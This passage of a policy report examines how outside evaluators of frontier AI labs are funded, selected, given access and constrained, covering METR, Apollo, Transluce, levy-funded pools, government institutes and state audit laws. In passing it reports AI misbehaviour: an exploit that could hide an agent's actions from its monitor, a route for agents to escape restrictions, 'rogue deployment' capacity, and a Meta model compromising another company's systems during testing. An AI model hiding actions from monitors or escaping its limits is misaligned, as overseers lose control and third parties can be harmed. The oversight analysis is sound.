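Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the reasons, but it can't reveal the material itself. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 would have let the developer block the whole report.

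Reuters wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits to METR, but an earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed them as things Anthropic could redact. The difference matters because evidence METR has seen can shape its conclusion even if Anthropic later redacts it. Excluding architecture is most likely to cause trouble, since a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning a monitor can read.

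### OpenAI's approved lists and attestations

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will examine OpenAI's monitoring.

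Apollo's terms put the most obvious limits on conversation. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about their manager may well decide not to approach Apollo, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

According to the rule Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can look for logs that show the gap. If it can't find any, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

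The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and a casual remark can look like an official admission in print. But OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation what somebody has said, and if only three people knew about the monitor, it could easily guess the source. A refusal is also hard for readers to interpret, because OpenAI might decline to confirm either a false rumour or an embarrassing fact.

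Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These reasons may be difficult to tell apart in practice, since a damaging fact about an internal system will usually be confidential too.

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly. A more serious restriction is that Transluce's public report can cover only released models, although Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. The public may therefore learn least about the models that embedded access was supposed to open to outside scrutiny. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's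 board, which can choose to act on them.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods. These can protect evaluators' judgement by barring them from joining the company they have just assessed, as with bank examiners. They can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor, which Charnock and colleagues recommend mainly to protect the company's secrets. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping evaluators from joining competitors, but the public has more to gain from a ban on joining the company they assessed.

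### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised employee-like access, but several people quickly said that OpenAI had not provided it. Transluce also wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive had signed the September letter asking for the access that highly privileged staff have, which suggests that Transluce accepted much less than it wanted.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the most specific criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. An employee without Slack access who could discuss work only with approved colleagues could do little of their job. She added that interviews matter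 because employees "tell you what you're missing".

Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had ideally wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it quotes come largely from OpenAI and the assessors.

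Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and that assessors had a way to obtain statements about things they learned informally.

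This is a fair defence of starting small, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details. But the terms make it fairly clear that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz called the four organisations good choices and was glad the programme existed at all, but he noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger promise.

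### Whether Anthropic's programme is large and free enough

Anthropic's terms are better on paper, but it has critics too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the announcement "the best news I've seen all week".

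A rough calculation with invented numbers supports Krell. Suppose Anthropic has 120 systems and procedures that matter for safety, and one person needs two weeks to examine each properly. Six people could examine 36 of them, or 30%, in a 12-week quarter. A full round would take 40 weeks, and by then many of the systems they examined first would have changed. METR would presumably start with the most dangerous areas, but a quarterly report from a team this size still can't support a claim that the whole company is safe.

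The arrangement is also voluntary. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to continue, just as OpenAI could. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need access to its building and laptops and cooperation from its staff, so it depends on Anthropic more than an outside tester would. An evaluator that has spent months learning one company's systems also has a lot to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

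### What the first reports reveal

The reports from 2026 suggest that evaluators have gained more freedom to say what is missing than to publish the evidence. The March exercise at Anthropic produced a 26-page report. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full version, while only some METR staff received a redacted one. In its published account, METR said that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

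The summer exercise at OpenAI was similar. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research had escorts on site and used devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape their restrictions and use all the permissions of the person they were working for. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. They also weren't free to disclose OpenAI's redactions.

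On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced its new terms, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not only the narrow categories Reuters had described in October.

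METR could at least disclose these limits in its report, which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This uncertainty makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts need to see evidence that can reasonably be interpreted in different ways. Readers would have lost little by relying on METR's summary if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

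Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. This explanation is plausible here, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would also help competitors. The argument would be weaker for a report on whether managers ignore safety warnings, so a later assessment on a less sensitive subject would better test how Anthropic uses its powers.

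### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and Meta have worked with METR in a more limited way, by taking part in its early 2026 risk exercise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which a model runs without authorisation for its own ends. METR drew partly on its embedded work at Anthropic for this assessment. At the other companies, it relied on its own tests of the models and on information the companies supplied.

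According to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk were among the executives who called for embedded evaluation in September. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord. But the accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and a company could comply without letting evaluators work in its offices. Meta has had its own reason to consider embedded evaluators since August, when reports emerged that one of its models had reached the internet during a hacking test and compromised another company's systems.

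### Whether closeness costs evaluators their distance

An evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff for four months will understand the company better but may find it harder to criticise it publicly. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. Weeks after its researcher finished at Anthropic's offices, METR (2026) publicly concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR also reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in October, while the two were presumably discussing further work. But these stays lasted only three weeks, and each involved one or two people. The newer programmes will show whether evaluators stay as blunt after several months.

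Less blunt reports may be worth accepting if embedded evaluators find more problems. Suppose a company has a serious hidden problem. An outside tester has a 20% chance of finding it and a 90% chance of reporting it clearly if found, so the public learns of it 18% of the time. An embedded evaluator has a 60% chance of finding it but, because of redactions and friendship, only a 50% chance of then reporting it clearly, so the public learns of it 30% of the time. The company, which can fix the problem, hears about it three times as often as it would from the outside tester. With these invented numbers, embedding would serve the public worse only if the embedded evaluator's chance of clearly reporting a problem it had found fell below 30%.

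People may read too much into a report that mentions no problems. If half of all companies have such problems and the embedded evaluator reports none at a particular company, the chance that it has one is still about 41%. A reader who assumed that evaluators always report what they find would put it at about 29%. The evaluator's impressive access would make readers more likely to make that mistake.

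An embedded team could preserve some distance by having colleagues who have never worked at the company review the evidence and the draft. Those colleagues would be more likely to notice when the team had started to accept the company's assumptions. Bank supervisors can do this because their agencies are allowed to keep and share what examiners find. METR's own reviewers could not have done it properly at Anthropic in March, because the full report on Anthropic stayed with the company.

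## Funding and choosing evaluators without the developer

Embedded evaluators can work only where a developer has let them in, and the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. Several proposals would take that choice away from the developer. They start from the premise that the developer-pays model combines three decisions that different people could make: who provides the money, who selects the evaluator, and who checks its work.

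### What each separation changes

| Decision taken from the developer | Incentive removed | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|
| Funding: the money comes from a levy, taxes or donors | An evaluator can't lose its fee by annoying the developer | A developer that still selects its evaluator can pick a lenient one |
| Selection: a fund, a public body or a lottery assigns the evaluator | Leniency no longer wins the next contract | The developer can still offer jobs and other business, or restrict access |
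| Checking: a second team repeats some of the work | Softening a report becomes riskier | The evaluator may still want to please the developer, and both teams may make the same mistake |

Existing arrangements often separate only one or two of these. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI selected it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to undergo an outside review and can choose the reviewer itself, but the bank pays. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors, while a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work.

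Who selects the evaluator matters because it affects Δp in the earlier condition for when softening a report pays, Δp × V > q × L. In the example with $5 million of future work and an expected loss of $1 million from exposure, softening pays only if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 20 percentage points. If a fund assigned the work and the developer could change that chance by only five points, the expected gain from softening would fall from $1.5 million to $250,000, which is less than the expected loss.

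*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers would still control access even if others funded and chose the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, can't stop evaluators' hopes of future access from influencing their current work. He also objects that its employment rules don't cover pending job offers. A pooled fund would have the same two weaknesses unless its rules addressed them.

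### How a fund could select and check evaluators

A lottery is the simplest way to assign work. The fund keeps a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk, removes anyone with a conflict of interest or no spare staff, and draws a name at random. Lobbying can't affect the result, but careless evaluators get as much work as good ones.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that a committee choose evaluators instead. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans. The committee would reject plans with inadequate methods, security or staff, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. Committee members would serve fixed terms and step aside if they had a conflict of interest. This process rewards skill but gives developers a few identifiable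 people to influence.

The fund would agree the fee before work began, and the findings could not change it. The proposal also rules out paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which would encourage false alarms. A fixed fee still lets an evaluator profit by doing less work, so the fund would pay in stages: when the evaluator finishes collecting data, when it hands over evidence others can inspect, and when it submits the final report.

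To keep evaluators honest, the fund would have a second team repeat a sample of assessments, chosen only after the reports are in. Suppose it repeats one report in five, and the second team recognises a softened report half the time. Each softened report then has a 10% chance of exposure, and an evaluator who softens five has about a 41% chance of being caught at least once. Doubling the sample would double each softened report's chance of exposure. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the unreleased model available for full repeats. Re-marking the saved transcripts would be cheaper, but it would not reveal that the first team had made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

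Tying evaluators' pay to accuracy is harder for AI than it was in the Gujarat pollution trial, because nobody knows the true danger of a new model. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might lead evaluators to use the same methods. Rare dangers are also a problem, because if only one model in ten has a dangerous ability, an evaluator who always reports "no danger found" is right 90% of the time.

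Planted cases would help with both problems. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are simulated. For AI, the fund could prepare a model with a known hidden ability and check whether the evaluator finds it. If half of the planted cases were dangerous, an evaluator who always reported that models were safe would score only 50%. Artificial flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high score would be encouraging but not conclusive.

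Rotating evaluators limits the friendships and commercial ties that build up over time. A successor may also notice what the previous evaluator left out. But rotation loses knowledge, and the loss is considerable when a newcomer needs weeks to learn a developer's systems. Replacing half a team at a time would keep some of that knowledge.

### The Koivula and Tlaie plan

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie combined several of these ideas in a short plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025. They based it on the German TÜV, an independent safety inspection system that began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. They want AI developers to create something similar before a disaster happens.

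Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fees of large American companies in the S&P 500. Philanthropists could add money. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first capital, possibly by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

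The fund would select and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, an assessor would need a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses, good internal security and approved methods, which the fund would update as the technology changed. The plan also includes several safeguards:

- A "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person has to check important work or decisions.
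- A limit on how long an assessor can work with a single company.
- A protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.
- Secure test environments and encrypted analysis, so that assessors can study a model without endangering its weights.

Even this small levy could matter because the field is so small. Four developers with qualifying spending of $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion would together pay $100 million a year. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the levy would fund 250 people, comparable to the few hundred who now do this work. Brundage and colleagues also think a small levy could support a substantial expansion.

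Under a levy on capital spending, though, two equally capable developers could owe very different amounts. A developer that owns its data centres records their cost as capital spending, while one that rents computing power records much of it as a running expense. Companies would also have to decide how much of a data centre counts as "related to" general-purpose AI. A charge on the total cost of computing power, whether owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to audit.

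The plan's bigger weakness is that it starts with voluntary contributions. A developer that stayed out would save millions of dollars and avoid an assessment it could not control, and the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies with credible assessments, but acknowledge that insurers will struggle to price risks that could affect the whole world at once. They therefore also want clear liability laws.

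*Key Institutional Considerations*, published in November 2026, goes further and proposes compulsory payment. One body would decide which evaluators qualify and inspect their work, while a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign the jobs. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto these tests and investigations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a single clearinghouse for both accreditation and funding. That would be simpler to set up, but a body that also funds evaluators may be reluctant to admit that it accredited a bad one.

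### One assessment from levy to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June and has paid this year's levy of $20 million on $40 billion of qualifying spending. If the levy is voluntary, the developer can put pressure on the fund by hinting that it may not pay next year. If the levy is compulsory, the developer can still dispute which spending counts, but it can't withhold payment to punish the fund for a particular report.

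In March the developer describes the model to the fund, which relies on that description to choose what to assess. The fund decides to commission one assessment of biological risk and one of hacking. If the developer plays down a new ability, such as controlling laboratory equipment, the fund may never order a test of it. The fund could reduce this danger by asking existing outside evaluators what they would examine.

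Suppose five biology evaluators are eligible, two of them are known to be lenient, and the fund picks one at random. The chance of getting a lenient evaluator is 40%. If the developer could reject two evaluators without giving reasons, it could remove two strict ones and raise that chance to 67%. *Key Institutional Considerations* would therefore let a developer challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

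The fund signs a contract for a fixed fee of $600,000 and 20 working days of access. The developer could still deliver the model a week late or omit the version without safeguards. The developer probably has the most power here, because the fund controls the evaluator's pay but not the developer's computers. One remedy is to let the evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that the developer can't get a pass by withholding information. Regulators and customers would have to treat that finding as bad news, or a developer might prefer it to a damaging result.

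During testing, a manager at the developer might tell the lead biologist that the company is hiring. Funding evaluators through a levy or choosing them by lottery would not remove the temptation to please a possible employer. A cooling-off period before the biologist could join the developer would help. The protected channel for reporting interference would also help if the biologist recognised the remark as a job approach.

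The evaluator concludes that the model gives novices significant help and sends a draft to the fund and the developer. The developer corrects a factual error and asks for three passages to be removed. Koivula and Tlaie's article does not specify who may cut or publish a report, which is a serious gap. The fund's contract could allow redactions only for trade secrets and dangerous technical details, with a third party to settle disputes quickly.

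The fund pays the last instalment and publishes the report before the model's release. It then selects this report at random for a repeat check. The second team gets a slightly lower score but reaches the same conclusion, and the fund publishes the second team's results too. The developer may still release the model, since the fund cannot stop it.

### Government institutes as evaluators

A government institute can test models without developer funding or a levy. It can also choose which risks to study, and UK AISI argues that this freedom helps make outside testing legitimate. But its access to unreleased models has so far depended on agreements that companies can leave, and its budget depends on politicians.

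UK AISI has the stronger finances. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, presumably to cover several years of its £66 million annual budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice its current annual budget.

The British government has its own ties to developers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a separate national biosecurity initiative, which is more than the £165 million the government is spending on it. The institute doesn't receive these credits, but a minister who relied on them might not welcome a harsh report about either company.

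Funding has not guaranteed evaluators access to models. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

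Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the effect and said the two governments were working closely. The request was for a delay, but a delay can make a pre-release test impossible. A foreign institute can therefore lose access even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

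The American institute, CAISI, has a much smaller budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million, including half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million.

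CAISI has had good access in some ways. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had frequently supplied versions with fewer or no safeguards. But neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on its results. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August, so outsiders could not tell what the White House was asking of developers.

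Political pressure on CAISI has been much more direct. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, which Transformer links partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

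Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. An institute could gain a larger budget and more attention from officials while the public learned less about its results.

The two institutes' experiences suggest that public funding needs its own protections. Transformer reports that the House bill would write CAISI's role into law, which would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A legal duty to publish, a director with a fixed term and a budget set for several years would address the events of 2026 more directly. None of these measures would secure access to a model. For that, an institute needs legal powers, such as those under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the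 Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* describes the European Commission's draft procedures for those powers.

### Objections to a central fund

Random assignment could select an evaluator without the right expertise. If only three of 12 evaluators understand biology, an unrestricted lottery would give a biological assessment to an evaluator that doesn't 75% of the time. Drawing only from those three solves this, but if one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, only one remains. A lottery therefore works best once there are more evaluators. Until then, the fund could let a specialist lead the assessment and randomly assign a second organisation to review it.

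A levy could also favour large companies. A flat charge of $10 million would be 0.01% of annual spending for a company that spends $100 billion and 20% for one that spends $50 million. Charging a percentage of spending avoids this, and the fund could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Hosting evaluators also takes engineers' time, which costs a small developer proportionally more, but the fund could pay part of that cost. Another problem is reliance on large contributors. In the four-company example, one developer provides 40% of the money, and if it can withdraw, the administrator will worry about offending it. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts from Meta's platforms, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for more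 money.

Developers will object that a fund spreads their secrets among more people. This is a good reason to limit how many people see a model, but the fund's administrator needn't be one of them. Under *Key Institutional Considerations*, the administrator pays the evaluator for reaching agreed stages and never sees the findings. Repeat checks involve another team, which could work on the developer's premises with the same security controls as the first, though some additional risk would remain.

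Capture of the fund itself seems the most serious danger. A developer that won over the fund could distort every report, not just the few that a single evaluator writes about its models. A politically appointed board would be vulnerable to the kind of pressure CAISI has faced. Even without any developer's involvement, a fund with a narrow view of AI risk could underfund other subjects. Fixed terms, public records of each assignment and an annual outside audit would make favouritism easier to spot. The fund could also reserve some grants for new evaluators. Governments and donors should keep paying for work outside the fund, because a single fund that paid for everything would make the field more dependent on one source than it is now.

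### What developers and governments have tried

The closest thing to a pooled fund for AI is the AI Safety Fund. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported its launch in October 2023, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and several philanthropies pledged an initial $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, initially distributed the money, with advice from a committee that included AI company representatives. This shows that competing developers can pay into a shared fund and let someone else distribute it. But the fund gives research grants and doesn't assign a developer evaluators it wouldn't have chosen itself.

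Repeat checks have been done only informally, as with SecureBio's virology test of GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have randomly selected finished AI risk reports for a second team to redo, assigned a frontier developer's evaluator by lottery, or paid evaluators for accuracy on planted cases. Brundage and colleagues say the evidence for alternatives to developer payment is limited, even in other industries, and do not claim to know which would suit AI best.

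The members of the Frontier Model Forum could test some of this without waiting for a law. For the next 20 outside assessments, an independent administrator could pick half of the evaluators at random from a list of qualified candidates, while developers chose the rest as usual. The administrator would pay every evaluator the same fee and send all 20 reports to reviewers who did not know how each evaluator had been selected. Twenty reports would be too few to detect a small bias, but they could reveal one as large as Gujarat's. They would also show whether developers give the randomly picked evaluators the same access as the ones they choose themselves.

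## Laws, audit standards and licensing for evaluators

Developers could refuse a trial of randomly assigned evaluators, but a legal duty would prevent that. By autumn 2026, Illinois had imposed such a duty on the largest developers, California had begun to regulate the auditors, and most leading developers had signed a European code that calls for outside evaluation.

### What each rule requires

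SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill. "Not reported" marks points about the Accord and the federal bill that public accounts do not cover.

| Rule | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who selects and pays? | What counts as independent? | What becomes public? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes: a yearly audit of large developers | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | A summary and a redacted report | From 1 January 2028 |
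| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | No operational or management dependence, and pay can't depend on the result | The state's criteria for verifiers; no duty to publish individual assessments | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register | The audited company | No interest likely to impair judgement, and no job talks during the audit | Details of the auditor; the report goes to the audited company | From 1 January 2029 |
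| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer selects and would normally pay | The evaluator is external and free from the developer's control | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the EU's AI Office | AI Act duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Promised, but voluntary | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Signed 29 September 2026 |
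| FRONTIER AI Act | Would be, twice a year | The Commerce Department would license evaluators; payment not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not law |

All four rules with published terms leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. They are mostly meant to make it safer for developers to pay their evaluators, by banning success fees and certain financial ties.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York had already made large developers publish safety frameworks, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that neither had ordered an annual audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law.

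The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

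This is an audit in the strict sense, a check of compliance with a standard, so the auditor needn't test a model at all. The developer also writes most of the standard. Suppose one developer promises outside testing of every model but misses one in five, while another promises it "where appropriate" and does none. The auditor would have to report a deviation by the first developer but could pass the second. Developers might therefore prefer vague promises, although a developer that weakened its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

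The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But the developer can make the auditor read material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor's colleagues to check the work.

The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It lists everyone involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

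State officials also receive the redacted copy. The law exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, which implies that officials may come to hold them, but the audit provision gives officials no clear right to them. This seems a mistake, because a state attorney general can keep a trade secret and is the reader most likely to act on a passage that the developer would rather hide.

The ban on financial interests would clearly exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban would exclude a firm with other business ties to the developer, such as Accenture, which works to promote Anthropic's tools. An auditor's hope of winning next year's contract presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, because the law expressly lets the developer pay the auditor.

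### California's two laws

Under California's AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without joining a state registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. A virology test such as SecureBio's would probably fall outside this definition.

Registered auditors can't audit their own work. They can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company within the past 12 months, and nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job there during it. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban, so auditors can start job talks with the company as soon as the audit ends.

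AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe anything the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require publication. The public benefits mainly from a registry of auditors and a way to report misconduct, which can lead to an auditor's removal.

SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risk. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop the application process and criteria by January 2028, and the first designations could come later. No developer has to use one of these organisations, and the law allows them to charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates".

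The final law is much weaker than the first proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have rewarded developers for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The final law also omits the state commission and the audits against an "advanced safety standard" proposed in a later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described.

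### The European Code, the Accord and the federal bill

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks but lets them do so internally. A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. It can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search.

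An exception for a shortage of evaluators is understandable, since the alternative might be a worthless test by amateurs. But a developer could worsen the shortage by offering a low fee or a short deadline. A developer that goes ahead without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty and explain its decision to the AI Office. Developers can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and try to show compliance with the Act another way.

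The White House Accord has fewer visible obligations. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies promise to use an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could claim to have kept its promise by hiring a firm to check its paperwork or by commissioning one model test.

The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would be stricter than any of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes it as a bipartisan bill that would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The bill entered Congress in July 2026, and in October the paper still listed its status as introduced.

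A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also rely on licensed evaluators but would override some state AI laws. If Congress passed it, the Illinois audit might never take place. Illinois can also choose to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, if the federal rule includes independent audits that are at least as strict.

### The conditions an evaluator needs

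A law can require an independent audit without defining what counts as one. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed mainly for financial statements. These standards are useful for evidence and record-keeping, but offer little help in judging whether testers have tried hard enough to draw out a model's hacking ability.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to fill part of this gap by setting minimum conditions on access, payment and recusal. The access conditions cover time as well as the right version of the model, so SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra fell far short of them. The payment conditions stop a developer from rewarding a favourable result.

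Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the work. If one of an evaluator's eight biologists is married to a manager at the developer, the other seven do the evaluation without her. This is a sensible compromise in a small field, where excluding the whole organisation might leave nobody qualified. It works less well when the person with the conflict runs the organisation, because the staff doing the evaluation still report to that person on everything else.

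AEF-1 is voluntary, but laws could give it more force. SB 813 requires the Californian agency to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and an Illinois auditor could cite AEF-1 as a best practice. Lawmakers would still need to fix the weaknesses in how AEF-1 treats future access and pending job offers. They should also ask people outside the Forum to review it, because the Forum's members are writing rules for a market they compete in.

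### Levels of assurance

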